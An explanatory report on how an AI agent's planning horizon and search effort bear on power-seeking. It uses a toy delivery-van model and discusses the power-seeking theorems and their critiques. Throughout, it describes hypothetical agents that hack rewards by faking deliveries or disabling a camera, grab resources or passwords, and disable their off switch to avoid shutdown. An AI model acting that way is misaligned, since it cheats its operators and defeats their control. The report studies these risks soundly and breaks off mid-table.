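# Planning horizon and search effort in AI agents: which one drives resource acquisition, and which is safer to limit

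## What planning horizon and search effort are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that repairs software by running commands. Two different changes can make an agent a stronger optimizer, meaning better at scoring highly on whatever goal it has. One is to lengthen its planning horizon, which is how far into the future it considers consequences when choosing an action. The other is to raise its search effort, which is how much it examines before it acts.

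The difference matters in AI safety because many researchers expect strong optimizers to gather money, computing power or influence, and to resist shutdown, whatever their final goals. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. But "strong" here could mean that an optimizer plans far ahead, searches thoroughly, or both, and a developer who wants to limit the danger needs to know which.

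### The parts of an agent

Software that drives an electric delivery van might have four options at every stop: deliver one of three nearby parcels, or charge the battery. Each option is an action. After each action the software receives a reward, a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for anything else. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, or gives each action a probability. "Always deliver the nearest parcel" is a policy. Before it acts, the software may simulate each option and then the options that would follow. The simulated situations form a search tree, with the current stop at the root, four branches from the root, and four more from the end of each branch.

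Charging earns no reward, but an empty battery ends the deliveries, so the van still has a reason to charge. This is an instrumental incentive, a reason to bring something about because it helps with a further goal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a more exact definition from work on causal diagrams, under which an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could achieve higher utility by controlling that variable directly. By that definition, the software would have an incentive to control a second van and its own off switch.

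An agent can have an incentive to acquire resources and never find an action that serves it. So a reasonable first guess is that the planning horizon determines whether the incentive exists, and search effort determines whether the agent finds a way to act on it.

### How far consequences count

The simplest planning horizon is a cut-off. The agent adds up the rewards of the next T steps and ignores everything later. With T = 1, the van never charges, because charging brings no reward in the next step.

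The more common form is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each further step into the future. The agent maximizes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the next action. If the van earned 1 at every stop forever, this sum would be 1/(1−γ), the same as an undiscounted total over that many stops. Researchers therefore call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. It is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. An agent whose choices depend only on immediate or near-term reward is called myopic.

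Rewards beyond the effective horizon still influence an agent's choices. At γ = 0.99, rewards beyond the hundredth step hold about 37% of the total weight. Even at γ = 0.9, a reward of 200 parcels 50 steps later slightly outweighs one parcel now, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. With a cut-off at T = 10, the agent would ignore that later reward, however large it was. This difference between discounting and a cut-off matters for anyone trying to make an agent safe by shortening its horizon.

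The choice of γ is partly a matter of taste. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which describes an ideal agent with no limits on computation, calls the choice of horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model. One natural reading is that γ is the agent's probability of surviving each step, which makes 1/(1−γ) its expected lifetime. Hutter also considers discounts that fall off more slowly, under which the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age even though the discount rule stays the same.

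Changing γ alone can reverse an agent's choice, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5, and drops to about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The agent takes this branch only for intermediate values of γ, because a longer horizon gives more weight to later costs as well as later gains.

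Whether a horizon is short depends on the task. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared two agents on tasks that required gathering observations before committing to a decision. One agent explicitly valued information, and the other planned only for reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, nominally a ten-step horizon, the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a choice between uncertain payoffs. At γ = 0.99, the information-valuing agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on the first task and 22 on the second. The ten-step horizon had been too short for the value of later observations to affect the present choice.

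An agent can also plan with a different horizon from the one its designer cares about. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon, over which success is measured, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the planner. It shows that when an agent has learned its model of the world from little data, a shorter planning horizon can do better even when performance is judged over the longer evaluation horizon, because a planner with a long horizon overfits the errors in the model.

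Their explanation, which bears directly on safety, is based on counting the policies that could be optimal for a fixed reward function as the workings of the environment vary. When γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every situation. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. When γ is close to 1 and rewards differ enough between situations, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S is the number of situations. With 2 actions and 10 situations, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. More search does not enlarge the set, because the count already assumes perfect optimization.

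### How much the agent examines

Search effort can be measured in several ways, one of which is the number of candidate plans an agent compares. In best-of-n, the agent draws n candidate actions from a distribution called its base policy, then takes the one that scores highest. Current language-model agents can work with few candidates. The planner in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) may write up to four candidate plans per task, and it wrote an average of 3.35 over 15,598 runs.

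Game-playing programs more often count simulated positions, the nodes of the search tree. For a language model that reasons in text before answering, the most convenient count is reasoning tokens, the word fragments it generates as it reasons. The measures are related but do not convert at a fixed rate. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game and reconstructed a tree from every move the models considered in their written reasoning. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used more tokens, built larger trees and won more often at a higher reasoning setting.

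A search tree of a given size can be wide or deep. Search breadth is how many alternatives the agent compares at a given step, and lookahead depth is how many steps ahead it explicitly simulates. Effort spent on depth may be wasted, since the models in that experiment wrote out deep lookahead but then mostly chose moves as if they had ignored it.

### Other things called "horizon"

Suppose the van software uses γ = 0.99, simulates three stops ahead, and must finish a round that would take a human driver eight hours. Its planning horizon is about 100 stops and its lookahead depth is 3, while the eight hours measure the length of the job.

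Writers use "horizon" for all of these. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), "planning horizon" is the number of steps an agent plans before it starts executing, which is close to lookahead depth. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions the task requires, regardless of which system attempts it. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" in another sense, for a quantity that bounds how much experience an algorithm needs to solve an environment.

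Planning horizon is most likely to be confused with the task time horizon, which the AI evaluation organization METR publishes for new models. The task time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a measure of a task's difficulty, not of how long an AI can act autonomously. METR (2026) adds that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because each problem can be solved independently.

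None of this measures how much weight a model puts on distant consequences. That weight may well rise with the length of job a model can finish, because a day-long job usually takes some regard for later steps. But a model could also finish such a job by choosing whatever looks sensible at each step. A chess program whose objective depends only on the final result has a planning horizon of the whole game, yet it cannot do METR's software tasks.

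### Why depth costs effort

Planning horizon and search effort are separate ideas, but in a plain search, looking further ahead takes more effort, and a limit on effort limits how far ahead the agent can look. If an agent has b options at each step and simulates every sequence to depth d, it visits about b^d positions. With four options at each step, it reaches 64 positions at depth 3 and about a million at depth 10. Chess offers around 35 legal moves in a typical position, so searching four single moves ahead means visiting about 1.5 million positions.

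An agent that relied on full search alone could have only a short planning horizon. The table gives the depth the search would need to cover 99% of the discounted weight, and the size of the tree with four options at each step.

| γ | Effective horizon | Depth covering 99% of the weight | Positions at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | about 16,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |
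| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | about 10²⁷⁶ |

An agent can search deeper by discarding options. If the van software kept only the two most promising options at each stop, it could reach depth 20 instead of 10 with a million positions, but it might discard the best route early. For language-model agents, each position also takes a lot of computation. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), the agent calls a language model at each position to propose actions, simulate their results and estimate how good those results are, and the computation required grows with both depth and the number of branches.

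From this alone one might conclude that a cap on search effort is also a cap on foresight. It isn't, for two reasons.

### How an agent can be far-sighted without searching

A value function V(s) estimates all future reward from a situation s. An agent that has V can score each option as the immediate reward plus γ times V of the situation the option leads to, and pick the highest. For the van, that takes four simulated steps and four look-ups. If V is exactly right for the best possible policy, this one-step search picks the same action as a complete search of the future, so the agent doesn't have to search the 10²⁷⁶ positions when it chooses.

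An agent with a learned value function can account for distant consequences with little search because it learned to estimate their value during training. Over many rounds of experience, it adjusted the value of each situation toward the values of the situations that followed. Learned value functions contain errors, which deeper search usually helps correct. But the agent's planning horizon depends on the discount factor γ used to train its value function, so an engineer would learn almost nothing about that horizon by counting simulated positions.

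The other route is to store the results of search in the policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, approximately solves the problem of maximizing reward over the whole sequence of actions. The trained policy can then carry out a long plan without simulating anything. Similarly, in best-of-n, if the base policy already favours far-sighted actions, the candidates will be far-sighted even when the score used to rank them is not.

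Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained with γ = 0 can still have a policy that works over long periods, much as models trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. A designer can also build foresight into the reward by having an overseer approve actions that look useful for later.

Search effort can grow without adding foresight. In beam search, for example, the agent extends many partial plans side by side and keeps the best few at each step. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) observes that this widens the search but still ranks plans by the step-by-step scores they have collected so far, without evaluating what each plan leads to.

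### Four kinds of agent

Because the dimensions can come apart, all four combinations are possible. In the van they would look like this:

| | Light search | Heavy search |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | Delivers the nearest parcel | Compares ten thousand ways of making the next delivery and takes the highest-scoring one |
| **Long horizon** | Checks four options against a learned estimate of all later deliveries | Builds a large search tree and applies the same estimate at the ends of its branches |

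A short-sighted agent that searches hard can still behave badly. If it searches ten thousand ways of making a delivery, it may find one that triggers the "delivered" signal while the parcel stays in the van. This is reward hacking: getting high measured reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step when one bad action earns the reward. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. For example, the van might disable the depot's camera and later log parcels it never delivered. Disabling the camera earns no reward at the time, so a fully myopic agent has no incentive to do it for the sake of the later reward.

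The far-sighted agent that searches little, by contrast, has reasons to prepare for later rewards, but it can act on them only through options that its base policy proposes and its value function rates highly. The safety case for limiting planning horizon or search effort depends on which of them gives an agent reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, and on whether a short-sighted agent that searches hard is safer than a far-sighted one that searches little.

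## A small model of when an agent acquires resources

The following model, invented for this report, illustrates how planning horizon and search effort combine. Suppose the delivery van can either deliver 1 parcel per step, or spend k steps collecting a trailer, delivering nothing in that time, and then deliver m parcels per step. The trailer stands for any resource that the agent values only for what it makes possible later.

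Economists have used the same set-up for more than a century. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, described a fisher who can catch 3 fish a day by hand, or spend a month making a boat and net and then catch 30 a day. Over a year, the first method yields 1,095 fish and the second 10,050.

### When the trailer is worth collecting

With a cut-off at T steps, working throughout earns T. Collecting the trailer first earns m(T − k), because the agent has only T − k steps left in which to use it. Collecting it pays when

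m(T − k) > T, which rearranges to T > mk/(m − 1).

With k = 3 and m = 3 the threshold is 4.5, so the agent gets the trailer only if its horizon is at least 5 steps. At T = 4 it would earn 3 parcels with the trailer and 4 without. At T = 5 it would earn 6 with the trailer and 5 without, and at T = 20 it would earn 51 with and 20 without. The fisher's threshold is 33.3 days, so a fisher who plans in whole days keeps fishing by hand unless the horizon is at least 34 days, which is long enough to justify building the boat.

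With a discount factor γ and no end date, working is worth 1/(1 − γ) and collecting the trailer is worth mγᵏ/(1 − γ). Collecting the trailer is therefore better when mγᵏ > 1. For k = 3 and m = 3, this requires γ above about 0.69, which corresponds to an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of about 3.3 steps. This is shorter than the five-step cut-off because a discounting agent still gives some weight to every later delivery.

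| Resource | Steps to get it (k) | Earnings per step afterwards (m) | Shortest cut-off at which it pays | Discount factor above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| The trailer | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Very productive | 3 | 10 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Barely productive | 3 | 1.1 | 34 | 0.97 |
| Slow | 30 | 3 | 46 | 0.96 |

A cut-off of k steps or fewer removes the incentive, however productive the resource. With discounting at any γ above 0, the agent will still acquire a resource that is productive enough. For example, an agent with γ = 0.5 will spend three steps acquiring a resource that multiplies its earnings by more than 8, and an agent with γ = 0.1 will do so if the multiple exceeds 1,000.

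People behave roughly as the threshold predicts. *Strategic housing decisions and the evolution of urban settlements* describes fieldwork in Botswana in which residents who expected to stay longer in a camp invested more in its structures.

A longer horizon can justify acquiring more resources, as well as acquiring any at all. Böhm-Bawerk thought that returns would fall as investment grew. In his example, the first year of investment adds £20 to a worker's annual product and the tenth adds ten shillings. Suppose a second trailer also takes three steps to collect but raises earnings only from 3 to 4 per step. Collecting both beats collecting one when 4(T − 6) > 3(T − 3), which requires a horizon of at least 16 steps.

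### Whether the agent finds the plan

So far the agent has known how to get the trailer. Suppose instead that it has 10 possible actions at each step, that one exact sequence of three collects the trailer, and that every other plan amounts to ordinary work. A plan drawn at random then starts with the right sequence with probability 1/10³, or 0.001. If the agent draws n plans and takes the best, the chance that at least one includes the trailer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. (A thousand random draws don't guarantee success because some of them repeat.)

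The table gives the chance that the agent collects the trailer.

| | Light search (n = 10) | Heavy search (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon (T = 4)** | 0% | 0%, although it finds the plan 63% of the time |
| **Long horizon (T = 20)** | 1% | 63% |

The first guess holds in this version. The agent acquires the trailer only if its horizon is long enough to make the plan worth choosing and it searches enough to find the plan. At T = 4, more search doesn't lead to acquisition, because the agent rejects the trailer whenever it finds that plan. At T = 20, the agent would gain 31 parcels from the trailer, but with ten draws it almost always misses the plan.

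When an acquisition takes more actions, the search it requires grows much faster than the horizon it requires. If the sequence has six actions instead of three, the shortest sufficient horizon rises from 5 steps to 10, while the number of possible sequences rises from a thousand to a million. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove the corresponding worst case for learning, in which an algorithm may have to try almost every sequence of actions because only one earns a reward.

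A developer might conclude from the table that limiting either dimension is enough. Small changes to the model break that conclusion.

### Harm in a single step

Suppose one action in 10,000 makes the parcel counter record ten deliveries that never happened. The reward arrives immediately, so even an agent with T = 1 prefers this action to an honest delivery. It takes the action if its search finds it, and the chance of that is 0.1% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 10,000. This is the single-step reward hacking that Farquhar and colleagues describe. A shorter horizon can't prevent it, because T = 1 is already the shortest possible.

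A longer horizon might even discourage the fraud. If the operator notices it and grounds the van for good, the exploit earns 10 parcels in total, which is more than the one honest delivery possible at T = 1 but fewer than the twenty possible at T = 20.

The exploit could also bring in resources. If the highest-scoring action happens to charge customers' accounts, a fully myopic agent gains money even though it had no instrumental incentive to collect it. A short horizon removes the agent's reason to gather resources for later use, but the agent may still acquire them as a side effect.

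### Resources close at hand

The trailer took three steps to collect. A resource that takes only one step and triples earnings is worth collecting at T = 2, where the agent earns 3 parcels with it and 2 without. It is also easy to find, because with 10 possible actions, ten random draws include the right one 65% of the time. In the table, a horizon of 4 and a search of 10 plans each looked like a strong limit, but an agent with both limits still acquires this resource in most cases.

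For software agents, a valuable resource such as a stored password or a larger computing allowance might be only one command away. How short the horizon must be therefore depends on how quickly the agent could acquire something useful in its environment, which a developer may not know in advance.

The same arithmetic applies to shutdown. Suppose the operator will switch the van off after s more steps, and disabling the switch takes d steps, during which the van delivers nothing. The van delivers s parcels if the agent leaves the switch alone and T − d if the agent disables it, so disabling the switch yields more when T > s + d. If disabling the switch takes one step, the agent needs a horizon of at least 102 steps to gain from preventing a shutdown 100 steps away, but only 3 to gain from preventing a shutdown one step away. A short-sighted agent would therefore ignore a distant shutdown but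 could still resist an imminent one.

Even very short lookahead can be enough to avoid a nearby threat. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a set of Atari games for testing agents, describes a test of breadth-first search, a method that expands every option to the same depth. The search reached only about a third of a second ahead. In many games, that was enough for the agent to collect immediate rewards and avoid death, "but little else".

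### What the agent already favours

Random plans are a poor description of a trained agent. If the base policy proposes collecting the trailer half the time, two draws include it 75% of the time and three draws 87.5%. The far-sighted light searcher in the table, with ten draws, would then collect the trailer almost every time. A cap on search limits how far an agent can depart from its usual behaviour, so it gives little protection when that behaviour already includes acquiring resources.

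*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) used repeated sampling to measure coverage, the share of problems that a language model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. When coverage was plotted against attempts on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so a better model needed fewer attempts to reach the same coverage, by a roughly constant factor. In the trailer model, raising the base policy's chance of proposing the plan from 0.001 to 0.01 has about the same effect as drawing ten times as many plans.

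An agent needs less search if it gets hints along the way. The trailer sequence gives no sign of progress until it is complete. If the agent could tell after each action whether it was correct, it would need at most 30 trials, 10 for each of the three steps, instead of up to 1,000. A good value function gives this kind of signal. Laidlaw and colleagues found that hints are common in practice. In about two-thirds of 155 game and maze environments, an agent could act optimally by estimating how well each action would turn out if it acted randomly afterwards, then taking the best one. They also found that starting from a pre-trained policy changed how much experience an agent needed, and that their measure of difficulty predicted the change.

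A developer can also make acquisition less likely by changing the base policy, as well as by limiting the horizon or the search. If training cuts the chance of proposing the trailer to one in a billion per draw, a million draws have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

### Many small searches

Agents usually plan more than once. A light searcher that draws 10 plans for each of 100 decisions draws 1,000 plans in total, so it has the same 63% chance as the heavy searcher. A cap on search per decision is therefore much weaker than a cap on search over the agent's lifetime.

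This result depends on the job being long. With a fixed deadline 20 steps away, the trailer stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5 steps remain, so the agent gets only 16 useful searches, or 160 draws, and its chance of finding the plan is about 15%. The result also depends on the agent remembering the plan it has found. If it started its search again at every step, and lost its progress whenever it failed to find the next part of the sequence, its chance of completing the sequence from a given start would fall from 1% to about 0.06%.

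For a deployed language model, the draws come from many users as well as many steps. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of at least one bad output as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the behaviour. In its study of requests for dangerous chemical instructions, this total could be high even though no single query was likely to produce them.

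Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 system prompts. They used samples of at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer among as many as 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no prompt in the small sample had made that answer more likely than not. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions might not match what a model does in open-ended work. Still, the forecasts suggest that a developer can learn something about rare choices before they occur.

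Finding examples of such behaviour still takes a lot of work. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for sampling realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of drawing ordinary transcripts, keeping those that show the behaviour and fine-tuning the model on them.

Replanning can also make a horizon cut-off ineffective. Suppose the agent can upgrade the van repeatedly, each upgrade takes three steps and triples the van's earnings, and the agent always plans five steps ahead. It first plans to upgrade once and then deliver for two steps, which earns 6 parcels instead of the 5 it would earn by delivering throughout. After that upgrade, it plans another five steps, and upgrading again would earn 18 parcels instead of 15. It keeps upgrading for as long as upgrades are available, without delivering a parcel. With a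 fixed deadline at step 5, it would have upgraded once and delivered for the remaining two steps.

An agent with a moving cut-off can gather far more than any of its five-step plans requires. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) cites a general result by the economist Robert Strotz that, among discount rules that move forward with the agent, only a constant γ never leads it to abandon its earlier plans. But a constant γ would not necessarily solve the upgrading problem. If γ is above 0.69, tripling every three steps outpaces the discount, so postponing work always looks better.

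### What the model assumes

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that every draw has the same independent chance of including the plan. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when this chance varies between problems, applying the formula to the average chance overstates the chance of success. Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of including the plan in a tenth of situations and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.001, and with ten draws the agent finds the plan about 1% of the time, as before, so a test with few draws would not reveal the difference. With 1,000 draws, the agent finds the plan 10% of the time instead of 63%.

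Variation can also reverse a comparison between two agents. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example in which one model solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 per attempt, and another solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first has a higher average on a single attempt, 53% against 13%, but with 100 attempts per problem it averages about 70% and the second nearly 100%. If these were chances of proposing an acquisition, a developer who tested each agent once per situation would wrongly expect the second to be safer under heavy search.

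The model also assumes that an agent recognizes the best plan when it finds it. Bay and Yearick examined a small language model that answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. An agent that ranks plans with an unreliable score may likewise find the trailer but choose something else.

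The horizon affects how often the agent makes this kind of mistake. Suppose the agent's estimate of each plan has a random error with a standard deviation of one parcel, and the trailer is among 1,000 candidates. At T = 5 the trailer is better by only one parcel, and the agent picks it about 2% of the time, because some ordinary plan usually gets a higher estimate by chance. At T = 20 the advantage is 31 parcels, and the agent picks it almost every time. So with imperfect scoring, acquisition can keep increasing as the horizon grows well past the exact threshold.

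Other assumptions favour acquisition. Nobody guards the trailer or punishes the agent for taking it, and the agent can survive k steps without earning. Böhm-Bawerk's fisher, by contrast, needed a loan of 90 fish to live on while building the boat.

The model is so simplified that it can show what is possible but not how often it happens. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, defend this use of very simple models that don't derive from a well-tested theory. Their main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents move if too few of their neighbours are of their own colour. Segregation emerges even when the residents would prefer mixed neighbourhoods, so the model shows that strong racist attitudes aren't necessary for segregation, but not what caused it in Chicago. The trailer model likewise shows that an agent can search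 hard without acquiring anything, and that a fully myopic agent can still do harm. Estimating how likely either outcome is requires experiments on real agents.

An earlier toy model set both planning horizon and search effort to their maximum. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe of regions made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about one region, and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, every best strategy destroys all the usable bits in that region except perhaps one.

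This agent always takes the best strategy available, so it never fails to find a plan. It also judges a strategy only by the final state, so waiting carries no penalty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can't show when an agent with limited reasoning would start to behave this way. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* focuses its criticism of the more general power-seeking theorems on two models, including this one.

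## What the power-seeking theorems say about horizon and search

The other model in Thorstad's critique covers a much wider range of environments. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in certain environments, a perfect optimizer would keep its options open for most of the goals it might have. Because the theorem assumes perfect optimization, search effort is always at its maximum, but the discount factor can vary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that optimize weakly or not at all.

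### How the theorem measures power

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of situations called states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Researchers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which is a state the agent can never leave.

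Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They write the formal quantity in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward any policy can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a reward per step, which stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

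Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent has no choice left. If the agent can choose between two states and remain in either, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in which the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave after one step. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because having to leave after one step barely affects a short-sighted agent, and it falls to about 0.58 when γ is near 1.

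POWER therefore measures control over the part of the future the agent cares about. For example, suppose one room offers a choice of ten states for a single step, then leads to the same final state whatever the agent chose. A second room, the waiting room, offers no choice for one step, then lets the agent pick one of ten final states to stay in forever. As γ approaches 0, the POWER of the first room approaches about 0.91 and that of the waiting room approaches 0.5. As γ approaches 1, these values swap, and the two rooms have equal POWER at γ = 0.5. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.3 would change which kind of power the agent has reason to gather, but the agent would still have reason to gather power.

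The ranking of states also depends on which goals are averaged over. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved that no definition of power can avoid this. Even among goal-generating processes that treat all outcomes alike, no complete ranking of situations correctly predicts for every process which of two situations an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose.

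Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and get one of the other nine at random, or raise one outcome's chance to 25% and leave each of the others with about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule it out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise its chance to 25%, because ruling out another outcome would give it only an 11% chance of what it wants. So neither option gives more power to both agents.

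Tarsney finds that when one situation offers everything another does and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the richer one. If the extra options also let the agent improve on every mix of outcomes it could otherwise get, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the richer situation, even at some risk. Most real choices open some options and close others, so Tarsney expects these results to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The results assume that agents care only about final outcomes, don't discount them, and always find the best strategy, which in this report's terms means a very long horizon and unlimited search.

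### The symmetry argument

In Turner and colleagues' proof, one action leads to a small region of states, and another leads to a large region that contains a copy of the small one plus an extra option. For any reward function that makes the small region strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the large region strictly better, because it then offers everything the small region offered before the swap. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour the small region can't outnumber those that favour the large one.

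"Most reward functions" has a special meaning here. Turner and colleagues define a reward function's orbit as the list of every way to reassign its rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reassignments make the first more likely to be optimal than the second as make it less likely.

A small example shows what γ does. An agent can choose "stop", which leads to one final state, or "hub", which leads to a choice of three final states. It stays forever in whichever final state it reaches. Five states have rewards: the hub, the final state after stopping, and the three beyond the hub. Five different rewards can be assigned to these states in 120 ways.

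At γ = 0 the agent compares only the hub's reward with that of stopping, so the hub is optimal in 60 arrangements. As γ approaches 1, the reward from the single step at the hub has a negligible effect on the choice, and the hub is optimal in the 90 arrangements where stopping does not lead to the best of the four final states. If all the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every arrangement is equally likely, so the chance that the hub is optimal rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

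For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance is 1/2 + γ/4 at discount factor γ, which gives 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9. Averaged over many goals, the attraction of having options grows smoothly with the horizon, whereas in the trailer model a known resource became worth collecting at a particular horizon.

This is consistent with the theorem, which Turner and colleagues state for every discount factor from 0 to 1, because their inequality allows ties. They note that at γ = 0, with independent and identically distributed rewards, neither action at their fork is more likely to be optimal. The stronger claim, that the action with more options is sometimes strictly more likely to be optimal, holds only for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

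Turner and colleagues define the γ = 0 case as the limit as the discount factor approaches zero, so their agent still uses later rewards to break ties. Ties are common in environments where few states have nonzero reward. Suppose just one of the five states in the hub example has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A fully myopic agent prefers the hub if the reward is there, prefers stopping if the reward is there instead, and is indifferent in the other three cases. An agent with γ = 0.001 prefers the hub in four cases out of five. Reducing γ almost to zero in such an environment therefore achieves very little.

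### What the theorem implies about shutdown

The version of the theorem that holds for every discount factor applies to few environments, because it requires the possible futures after one action to match, step for step, a subset of those after the other. Even the hub example does not meet this requirement, because the agent spends a step at the hub that has no counterpart after stopping.

Turner and colleagues' broader results are for γ = 1, which they interpret as maximizing average reward per step over an unlimited future. Temporary losses of reward then have no effect, and only where the agent ends up matters. Shutdown is a single terminal state. If the agent could instead remain forever in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player next to a ghost can die at once or survive and eventually reach one of thousands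 of other end states, so survival is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

It is less clear how much of this holds at a shorter horizon. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues don't give a general figure for how close γ must be, and they conjecture, rather than prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also show that optimal agents don't always seek POWER. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

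In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counting states can also predict harmless behaviour. A designer could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions would favour Dreamland if it were large enough. If stopping in the hub example led to a choice of nine final states instead of one, the far-sighted agent's chance of preferring the hub would fall from 3/4 to 1/4.

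Thorstad sees two replies that defenders of the theorem can give, both of which weaken their case. They can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then the shutdown problem has an easy fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

The objection is a good reason not to read 3/4 as a forecast about real systems, but the horizon still matters. With or without Dreamland, the agent at γ = 0 is equally likely to go either way. A longer horizon makes it respond to the options beyond the next step, which could as easily be harmless as dangerous.

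### Limiting search in the hub example

So far the agent has known the reward of every final state. Suppose instead that a far-sighted agent can examine only n of the final states beyond the hub, and compares the best one it finds with stopping. It goes to the hub unless stopping gives the highest of n + 1 independently drawn rewards, so it goes there with probability n/(n + 1). With three final states beyond the hub, that probability is 1/2 if the agent examines one, 2/3 if it examines two and 3/4 if it examines all three, so having more options gives the agent a reason to go to the hub only if it can compare them.

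With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of preferring the hub for any combination of horizon and search is

1/2 + γ × (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

The effects of horizon and search effort multiply, so the preference for the hub disappears if γ = 0 or n = 1. The table gives the chance for a hub that leads to 1,000 final states.

| Final states examined | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
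|---|---|---|---|---|
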